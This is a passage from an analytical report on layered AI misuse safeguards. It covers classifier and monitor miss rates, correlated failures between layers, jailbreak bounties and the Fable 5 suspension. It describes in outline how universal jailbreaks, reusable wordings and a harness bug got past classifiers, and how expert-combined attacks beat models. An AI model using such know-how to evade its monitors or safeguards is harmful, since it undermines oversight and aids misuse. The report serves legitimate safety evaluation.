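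In biology, the prompt check missed 12.3% of cases and the output check missed 10.3%. If the checks failed independently, both would miss 1.3% of cases, but they actually both missed 5.2%, four times as many. The correlation between their failures is about 0.39. The output check missed 42% of the cases that the prompt check missed.

In cybersecurity, the prompt check missed nearly everything that the output check missed. The prompt check missed 25.1% and the output check 20.2%. Their joint miss rate was 19.4%, compared with 5.1% if the misses were independent and a maximum possible rate of 20.2%. The correlation between their misses is about 0.82, and the highest possible value for these miss rates is 0.87. Adding the prompt check to the output check therefore raised recall by less than one percentage point.

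These correlations depend on a guess about the meaning of one undefined word, and they concern two checks inside a single monitor, which probably share blind spots. They can't be used to estimate the correlation between the model and the monitor, or between the monitor and account bans. Still, they are far from zero, and they are the closest thing in OpenAI's cards to a measurement of dependence.

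In GPT-5.6, the first stage for Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, combines two kinds of topic classifier. One kind reads the model's internal activations, and the other is an updated version of the older kind. Any one of the classifiers can send content to the reasoning monitor, so together they should miss less than a single classifier would, provided that the two kinds make different mistakes. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because OpenAI doesn't report recall separately for each kind. OpenAI also gives one set of figures for all three models, although Luna runs without the activation-based classifiers.

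OpenAI reports, as an early result, that its safeguards had a recall of 93.5% on key prompts from red-teamers attempting six test tasks. Outside experts helped OpenAI create the tasks to prepare for models that could help an expert develop a new biological threat. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "safeguards" here means the monitor alone or the monitor and the model together.

### How refusal scores depend on the test

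A refusal score depends on the test as well as the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the severe cases among biology prompts drawn from synthetic data, red-teaming and real traffic, a miss rate of 5.7%. On a later set of severe biology prompts, it refused only 10.3%, a miss rate of 89.7%.

The later set was the fixed list of hostile prompts, or static jailbreaks, on which OpenAI tested Astra. The comparison with Astra on the two tests looks like this:

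| Test of the model alone | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology refusal test, severe | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Biology refusal test, dual-use | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Static jailbreaks, severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Static jailbreaks, cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores don't represent their behaviour in real traffic, and the same caution applies to Astra's high scores. Prompts written to defeat earlier models are bound to be hard for those models, and they may be easier for a later model even if it is no more robust in general. Using an attacker that played no part in Astra's training solves only part of this problem. A fairer comparison would also need attackers that had put as much effort into defeating Astra as earlier attackers put into defeating its predecessors.

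Sol's prompt injection scores were also lower on stronger attacks. It scored 100.0% on known attacks hidden in the output of connected services, and 91.0% on stronger attacks in a similar format aimed at search and function-calling. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against it in 3.77% of indirect attempts. OpenAI has since retired the older tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to be informative.

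OpenAI also publishes rates with a different denominator. Before releasing Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The miss rate this implies depends on how many requests seek such material. If 100 in 100,000 do, the model misses 8.6% of them, and if only ten do, it misses 86%. Harm can therefore be rare in ordinary use even when a determined attacker would succeed easily.

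Claims of relative improvement are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Some of the increase could come from catching more attacks, and some from blocking a wider range of work that might be harmless. Readers can't calculate recall from this ratio without knowing how much harmful activity there was and how much of the blocked activity was harmful.

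### Tests with several layers switched on

SecureBio's BioTIER test, which measures a model and its surrounding safeguards together, found refusal rates of 82.9% for Astra and 66.2% for Sol. It counts an exchange as a refusal if the system blocks it or if a jury of models judges that the answer has no real substance. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best systems refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts by combining safeguards in the model with safeguards around it.

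SecureBio's figure of 66.2% for Sol's full stack is lower than either of OpenAI's own biology figures for the individual layers, which were 94.3% for the model's refusals of severe requests and 94.8% for the monitor. This would be impossible if all three figures came from the same set of requests, because the stack could then miss at most 5.2%, the miss rate of its best layer. The product rule would predict a miss rate of 0.3%, compared with the 33.8% that SecureBio measured.

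Correlation between the layers cannot explain that gap, so the tests must differ in their requests or in what they count as harmful. SecureBio may have marked for refusal some dual-use requests that OpenAI deliberately allows, and it noted in its assessment of Sol that the non-refused answers varied substantively in risk. The 33.8% is therefore not the share of requests for dangerous biological help that Sol fulfills. Still, multiplying OpenAI's two miss rates to predict the result of an outside test would have produced an error of more than a factor of 100.

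OpenAI ran another combined test on Sol in cybersecurity. It used a universal jailbreak found by automated red-teaming and measured how many tasks Sol could complete on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. Sol solved 83.6% without the jailbreak or any blocking, and 83.0% with the jailbreak and no blocking, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate fell to 10.0%. After further fixes, the same attack succeeded on none of the tasks.

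Unlike the separate rates, this test measured how well the blocking worked after the jailbreak had already defeated the model's refusals. The blocking stopped about 88% of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. But that figure applies to one attack, and the later 0% shows only that OpenAI fixed a weakness it knew about. The UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing before launch.

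The 10.0% figure also helps judge OpenAI's argument that an imperfect monitor is enough. OpenAI worries less about a jailbreak that works for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of exchanges. Taken literally, this argument implies that if a monitor independently misses 19.4% of harmful exchanges, an attack of 20 exchanges would go unnoticed less than once in 100 trillion tries.

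But misses within one attack are not independent. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the monitor can use it again, so the chance of getting through 20 times may be close to the chance of getting through once. The CyberGym tasks involved hundreds of tool calls, and the jailbreak still completed one in ten tasks before the fixes. Not every call looks harmful, so the test doesn't measure how correlated the misses are, but it does show that multiplying the miss rates fails badly against a reusable technique. OpenAI's decision to concentrate on universal jailbreaks therefore makes sense, since a single one would defeat its safeguards at every step.

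Access controls also make layers depend on one another. OpenAI measured how often Astra completes security work under its standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders. For proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw can be used in an attack, completion rose from 2.4% under the standard safeguards to 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised mock attacks, it rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

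The programme is meant to produce those increases, because defenders need such work done. But someone who takes over a vetted account also faces weaker blocking, so a failure of vetting raises the miss rate of the layers behind it. OpenAI limits the damage by keeping monitoring on and blocking the most dangerous categories for vetted users too. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even under Daybreak Blue. Estimating the reliability of the whole stack would require separate miss rates for ordinary and vetted accounts, and a rough estimate of how often attackers obtain vetted accounts.

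### The safety margin in Fable 5

Anthropic's classifier in effect estimates how dangerous a request looks and blocks it above a set threshold. A lower threshold gives a wider safety margin. Anthropic could set the threshold where requests start to look more dangerous than not. For Fable 5, it set the threshold much lower, so even a request that looks probably innocent is blocked unless it looks very clearly safe.

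As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. At the ordinary threshold, the classifier blocks 90 of the dangerous requests and 99 (1%) of the harmless ones. At the stricter threshold, it blocks 97 of the dangerous requests and 495 (5%) of the harmless ones. The stricter threshold lowers the miss rate from 10% to 3%, but it blocks about 57 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous request it catches.

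The wider margin may improve the whole stack less than it improves the classifier. If the model would have refused five of those seven additional requests anyway, the wider margin prevents only two more successful attacks but still causes the same 396 wrongful blocks. It helps the stack most when it catches requests that the model tends to answer, and a developer can find out whether it does only by testing the classifier and model together.

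A wider margin also works best on requests that look at least slightly suspicious. If a jailbreak makes a dangerous request look plainly harmless, the request passes under both the old threshold and the new one. Widening the margin may therefore catch more of the easy cases while still missing the hard ones, which are the most likely to get past other layers too.

In SecureBio's test, Astra had fewer misses and more wrongful blocks than Sol, which reflects this trade-off, although retraining also contributed to the change. Anthropic's posts give no comparable figures for Fable 5's margin. Anthropic says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but that figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, so it is neither a false-positive rate nor a miss rate.

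Anthropic publishes detailed lists of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. The prohibited group includes malware development, data theft and sabotage of physical equipment. The high-risk dual-use group includes exploit development and penetration testing (authorised break-ins to check a client's security), which Anthropic plans to block until it has better ways to confirm who is asking. Routine debugging and fixing known flaws count as benign, and Anthropic regards any blocks there as likely false positives caused by the margin.

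One boundary in these lists moves over time. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but to let it find flaws that those models can. When a competitor releases a better model, some forbidden requests become permitted. The classifier's recall could then change even if the classifier stays the same, because the set of cases it should catch has changed.

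Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, numbered from 0 to 4. Assessors score how much capability a technique gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can discover it. They may raise the level if the technique combines with other unfixed weaknesses to make the risk materially worse, but the size of the adjustment is left to their judgement. The scale grades techniques after someone has found them, so it doesn't give the probability that the layers will miss an attack.

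### The figures side by side

In the table, "safe" means the model refused or gave a harmless answer. A combined figure comes from a test with more than one layer running.

| Developer and model | Layer or system tested | Unit | Figure | Test attacker | Combined figure? | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Model alone, biology | Prompt | 87.9% safe | Prompts from expert red-teamers | No | Not estimated |
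| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Topic classifier | Item of biology content | 96.0% recall | None; resembles real traffic | No | Not estimated |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Reasoning monitor | Prompt or output | 83.8% recall | Fixed set with past jailbreaks | No | FAR.AI warned of a possible single point of failure |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Model alone, severe biology | Prompt | 94.3% safe | Fixed mix | No | Trained separately from classifiers to reduce it |
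| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Two-stage monitor | Test example | 94.8% recall in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity | Fixed mix | Both stages, without the model's refusals | Included between stages, not reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Model and blocking, cybersecurity | CyberGym task | 10.0% attack success, then 0% after fixes | One universal jailbreak | Yes, for that attack | Included, not separated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Model alone, severe biology | Prompt | 99.8% safe; 98.2% on static jailbreaks | Fixed mix; automated attackers | No | Trained separately from classifiers to reduce it |
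| OpenAI models, tested by SecureBio | Model and safeguards, biology | Request | 66.2% refused by Sol, 82.9% by Astra | Fixed set | Yes | Included, not separated |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Safeguards in ordinary use | Session | Triggered in under 5% | None | No miss rate | Not estimated |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Improved cyber classifier | Attempt with one technique | Over 99% blocked | One known technique | No | Not estimated |

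None of the combined figures covers every layer. SecureBio's test and the CyberGym test include the model and the blocking around it, but not account bans, identity checks or later investigation. Those layers act on people and accounts over weeks, so a test that scores single requests or tasks cannot include them. The combined figures also can't be broken down by layer, so a developer couldn't use them to predict the effect of replacing one.

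OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers, but neither 2026 card gives a correlation between their failures. If the company has run the model and the monitor on the same prompts, it could calculate one by counting the prompts that each missed and the prompts that both missed.

In all three cards, OpenAI describes the published account as a summary of an internal Safeguards Report and says it leaves out details that could help attackers. It also keeps its scenarios for new biological threats private because they could themselves be hazardous, though it shares them with selected outside experts. OpenAI drew on the internal reports when it decided that the safeguards were sufficient, but it doesn't disclose whether they contain a joint miss rate.

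The concern about attackers is a good reason to hide which kinds of request get past the monitor, but a weaker reason to hide a single joint miss rate for all layers. OpenAI already publishes recall figures for separate parts of the system, and an attacker would learn from the joint rate what proportion of attempts succeed, but not which ones.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its post on the cyber classifiers why it left out their miss rates. It does publish long lists of what its classifiers should block, which an outside group could use to build a test for Fable 5 that follows Anthropic's own definitions. The group would then only have to decide how hard its attackers should try. By contrast, OpenAI publishes recall but gives the exact wording of its monitor's policy only to selected testers, so outsiders can't check what the recall refers to.

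## Red-team hours, bounties and attack costs

An attack on the assembled system succeeds only if every active layer fails, so the count of successes already reflects any dependence between the layers. The tester doesn't need a correlation, a beta factor or a theory of hard cases to account for it.

Attacking the whole system can also expose faults that don't belong to any single layer. Anthropic ran a bounty program that paid outsiders for successful attacks on a model protected by classifiers. One entry at first looked like a complete success, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced it to an error in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the output as harmful. A recall test of the classifier alone would have counted those cases as catches.

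Like the combined figures from OpenAI and SecureBio, a bounty's success rate can't be broken down by layer and rarely includes the effect of account bans or patches. It also depends on who attacked, for how long, and what counted as a success.

### Anthropic's classifier bounties

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a bounty in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of its classifiers. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one technique that drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody won the full prize. No entry drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, and none drew answers to more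 than six with similar detail.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours from usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "more than 3,000" is a cautious figure.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on. The classifiers therefore let through about 5% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone. A developer can multiply this kind of conditional rate by the model's own failure rate without assuming that the two layers fail independently. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and nobody adapted them to the classifiers' responses.

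From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration that invited people to jailbreak a model into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

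Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and patch the weakness. Both points are fair, but the second means the demonstration provides no evidence of how well such investigation and patching work.

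In May 2025, Anthropic moved its testers to an invitation-only programme on Claude Opus 4 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports red-teaming results for several generations of classifiers. Testers faced eight questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it elicited answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

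| System | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade of such classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | None in full detail |

The first system had the same basic design as the prototype that nobody broke in over 3,000 hours. Testers still found four universal jailbreaks in it, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One likely reason is that Anthropic had set it to refuse only about 0.1% of ordinary chats, far fewer than the prototype refused. The prototype's record therefore did not hold for a version that people could use.

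Testers found about half as many vulnerabilities per query in the second system as in the first, but the counts are too small to establish an improvement. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, the second would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final version, which adds a detector that reads the model's internal activations. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

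### OpenAI's bounties and the UK institute's timings

OpenAI has run biology bounties since it released ChatGPT agent in 2025, but its announcements give the terms and not the results. For ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5, it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions from a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and kept the top prize at $25,000. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

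An unclaimed prize would be some evidence that an attack is difficult, but outsiders can't tell whether anybody has claimed these prizes because participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The GPT-5.5 terms apply it to every prompt, answer and finding. OpenAI may have doubled the prize because nobody won it, or because somebody did and the company wanted more people to try.

The prize conditions also make any future result hard to compare with Anthropic's. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI requires that the prompt work without triggering moderation. A prompt that gets all the answers but triggers moderation would fail this test, though it could still succeed against a system that only reviews flagged conversations later. The condition suits safeguards that rely on account enforcement, provided that enforcement is quick.

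The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to break a system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies reports that this time rose 42-fold for some models in six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, though the team still broke every system it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers put most of their effort into the areas they fear most.

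Davies attributes the longer times to safety engineering rather than to more capable models. Across the models he compared, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a developer can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

These times measure one skilled team's effort, so they are much closer to a per-attacker figure than a refusal rate is. But 7 hours of expert work would not delay a determined attacker for long, so much of the protection for such systems has to come from the late layers.

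### What a run without a find can show

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that one find doesn't make another more likely. The probability of no finds in T hours is then e<sup>−λT</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

If testers find no jailbreaks in n hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of finds is about 3/n per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of the bounty on Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so the upper bound is about 3 finds per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours.

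That bound is not very reassuring. At that rate, ten people who each worked a 40-hour week would have a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 hours without a find are too few to tell. To bring the bound down to one find per 100,000 hours, testers would need 300,000 hours without a find, or about 150 years of full-time work by one person. Butler and Finelli described the same problem for life-critical software.

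The same method gives a bound for each of Anthropic's programmes with published hours:

| Programme | Approximate hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper bound per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Public demonstration, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Final system of Cunningham and colleagues | 1,700 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Fable 5 cyber bounty | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |

Nobody broke Fable 5 in its bounty, but its upper bound is more than twice as high as that of the demonstration system, which somebody did break, because the demonstration involved more hours. The demonstration's observed rate was one find in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour bounty would end without a find about 76% of the time, so an equally breakable system would usually pass a test of this length.

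All of these bounds assume a constant rate, which is doubtful because attackers learn. In the demonstration, all four participants who answered every question did so in the last two of the seven days. If successes were equally likely on every day, this would happen less than 1% of the time. But participants had to work through eight levels, and the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have led them to work harder later. If 60% of the hours fell in the last two days, the probability would be about 13%. Anthropic doesn't give the hours for each day, so the late successes cast doubt on a constant rate but don't rule it out.

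If attackers learn as they go, the result depends on how the hours are divided among them. Suppose a jailbreak takes one person 30 hours of practice. Ten people spending 100 hours each might find it several times, but a hundred people spending ten hours each would never find it. The 183 active participants in the prototype bounty spent an average of about 16 hours each if the total was 3,000, or 26 if it was 4,720. In the later programme, Cunningham and colleagues found that the four universal jailbreaks against separate input and output classifiers took an average of 27 hours, and the one against the combined classifier took 100. Many participants in the prototype bounty may therefore have stopped before they had a realistic chance of success. Anthropic doesn't say how many people shared the 1,000 hours on Fable 5.

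Average discovery times are also misleading as estimates of the expected time needed to find an attack. The 27-hour average leaves out the hours of testers who failed. Estimating a discovery rate requires the total hours, but for these systems Cunningham and colleagues report the number of queries instead.

The bound also assumes that the testers resemble real attackers, and Cunningham and colleagues provide direct evidence against this. Bounty participants found no attack that made the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions in full detail, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bound based on that bounty would have been correct for its participants but not for the experts. The evidence on Fable 5 is similar, since AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in its brief trial, while the much longer bounty produced none.

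Testers may also have advantages that attackers lack, such as the automatic grader in the 2025 demonstration and, often, freedom from account bans. A bounty's figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real attacker. It is most likely to be too low for well-funded groups, which can spend more than a $15,000 prize would justify and have no reason to report what they find.

### The suspension of Fable 5

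Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Besides the bounty, it cited outside red-teaming organisations that had found no universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks. It also cited a partner's test in which the model complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, whether or not they used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

The first public challenge came shortly after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have removed the model's restrictions. Anthropic replied that he had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers, that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. If Anthropic is right, the classifiers worked as a backup when the model's refusals failed.

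The Amazon researchers' report had much larger consequences. Their technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for only three days (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

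Anthropic argued that the technique had given the researchers nothing they could not have got from weaker models. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic described the work as routine and defensive, and as a borderline case for the safeguards.

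The company still retrained its classifier to target the behaviour in the report. It says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

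This episode is consistent with both the bounty result and the launch statement. The bounty was for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic classes the Amazon technique as minor and, on 30 June, still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The launch statement did not say that every attack would fail.

Fable 5 produced an exploit demonstration, even though Anthropic's own lists put exploit development among the activities the model should refuse for now. This contradicts the idea that the classifiers block everything they are meant to block. If a demonstration for a flaw this easy doesn't count as exploit development, then the boundary of the forbidden category depends on how hard the flaw is, which would be difficult for a classifier to judge.

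Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addresses uplift, not whether the safeguards failed. It is convincing for the outputs in the Amazon report, because an attacker could have got the same code elsewhere. It is less convincing for the technique, which might also have worked on flaws that weaker models can't find or exploit. Running the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do would test this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to such models, but it doesn't describe such a test.

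Anthropic's claim that the retrained classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases also needs a sample size, which Anthropic doesn't give. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 attempts, all blocked, to be 95% confident that a classifier blocks a technique at least 99% of the time, and more if any attempt succeeds. Even a very large sample would apply only to this technique, not to the variations an adaptive attacker would try next.

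The bounty was also a poor guide to what would happen after release, because it counted universal jailbreaks and the government acted on a narrow one. A programme that also recorded narrow jailbreaks, and the tasks each one unlocked, would have given Anthropic and the government a better idea of what to expect. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

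### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, the outside organisation that had earlier tested ChatGPT agent, published attack costs in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team ran the same 1,500 attacks on the leading models of four developers. They built the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. A program made 1,000 of the attacks by combining components at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

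The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, Timm and colleagues tried each attack on eight requests per domain, retested the promising ones on 24 more, and used all 72 only for attacks that did well in both rounds. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one or more domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost per find, random search |
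|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

When the expert chose how to build the attacks, the share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. Both sets of attacks used the same components against the same models, so the difference comes from how the components were combined. This is further evidence that a success rate measured with one kind of attacker can't be used as the rate for another kind.

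The $58 and $278 figures are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker's cost for the first one would differ somewhat, because many of the finds are near copies and an attacker also has to confirm that a technique is reliable. Timm and colleagues separately estimate this cost at $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. For cybersecurity on Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average of $24, while the fuller estimate is $206. The ranking of the models is the same either way, but the dollar amounts are rough.

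The $14,200 comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such attacks would, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need more than 330 tries on average. Multiplying a bound like this by the cost of testing each attack gives a minimum expected cost. Timm and colleagues report the same minimum wherever their search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so it mainly reflects the size of the search and doesn't show that Fable 5 and Sol are equally strong.

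The bound is on the average cost, so Timm and colleagues interpret it too strongly when they write that an attacker will have to spend at least this much. A lucky attacker could spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and each attempt had the same chance of success, about one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak for less than $1,500.

The bound also applies only to attacks from this pool. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which change in response to the target's answers, because running them at this scale would cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The search therefore excluded the methods most likely to break the two models it failed to break. An attacker could pay less than $14,200 with better methods, or more without FAR.AI's software.

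The automatic grader may also have hidden some successes. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human judgements, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the grader missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the search found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the grader missed 11%.

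Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but the test can't separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of their quality. A single excellent classifier could produce the same zeros. To measure how much each layer adds to the others, FAR.AI would need to repeat the same attacks with the developers switching off one layer at a time.

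FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in 1,500 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't mean none existed for other methods to find. AISI found some before the model's launch, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports another that drew cyberattack assistance from the model. Before FAR.AI began, though, OpenAI may have fixed the ones AISI found, and a jailbreak can be universal by one definition but not another.

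## Experiments that measure whether layers fail together

Two experiments published in 2026 counted how often different layers fail on the same case, which the bounties and most of the developers' figures can't show. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August, since revised), Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around two small open models. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October), Yang gave the same dangerous actions to a layer of written rules and to four AI judges.

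### Three kinds of joint failure

Suppose a developer attacks two filters separately, and both let through instructions for the same forbidden task. The two attacks may have used different prompts, so perhaps no single prompt gets past both filters. The developer can test every prompt from each attack on both filters. Even if none gets past both, an attacker who targets the two filters together may find one that does.

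Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measure three different quantities:

1. whether attackers who face one layer at a time reach the same harmful goals past each of them
2. whether two layers miss the same prompt
3. how often an attacker gets past the assembled stack

The formula that turns a correlation into a joint miss rate needs the correlation between two layers' misses on the same prompts. A correlation across goals can't replace it, because two layers can be weak on the same goal even if no single prompt defeats both. A correlation measured on shared prompts still describes only those prompts, while an attacker facing the combined layers looks for new ones.

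### Seven layers around two open models

Two of the seven layers are filters, one that flags statistically unlikely text and one that flags unusual tokens. Two more are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one early in the network and one midway through. A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks the prompt and the answer for harmful content. The last two layers change what the model does. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other runs several altered copies of the prompt and uses the majority response.

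The protected models, both from 2023, were Vicuna-7B, which is easy to jailbreak, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. For each of 100 harmful goals, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search three times, from different random starting points, for a prompt that worked with one layer in place. On Vicuna, the search succeeded in 74% of attempts with no safeguard and in 72% to 75% with any one of five layers. Two other layers lowered the success rate further, to 65% for the one that uses altered copies and 3% for the guard model.

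Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the correlation between layers' failures by goal, and it ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 across the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model. These figures may not be strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses, because repeated attacks on Vicuna with no safeguard also tended to succeed on the same goals, with an average correlation of 0.620 between two runs.

Five of the fifteen pairs had a higher correlation than this baseline, by 0.026 at most. The three comparisons behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094, so no pair clearly exceeded it. The automatic grader that labelled attacks as successful or not was unreliable on borderline answers. When a human relabelled the most doubtful answers, the baseline became 0.594 and no pair exceeded it.

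Most of the correlation arose because some goals are easy to reach whichever layer is in place, as the theory of hard cases would predict. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each goal succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. That figure is for one model under one attack, and the same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation on Llama 2.

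A developer estimating the joint miss rate has to include the whole correlation, whatever caused it. The comparison with the bare model matters instead for choosing which layers to combine. A designer might choose the pair with a correlation of 0.488 over the pair with 0.646, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The guard model's correlations with the other layers were much lower, between 0.014 and 0.110. This is weak evidence that it fails on different goals than they do, because it had few failures to correlate with theirs. If a layer never fails in a test, its correlation with other layers can't be measured.

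The guard model's 3% also depended on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second one, a language model that reads the target's replies and revises its own prompts. It typically tested 24 candidates per goal, compared with 720 for the first attacker, and did much worse than the first against every other layer. But it got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 22% for the bare model, so the guard model, which had looked almost sufficient alone, added little protection. This comparison slightly understates the guard model's protection, because the searches against safeguarded models started from prompts found against the bare one.

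### The same prompts on every layer

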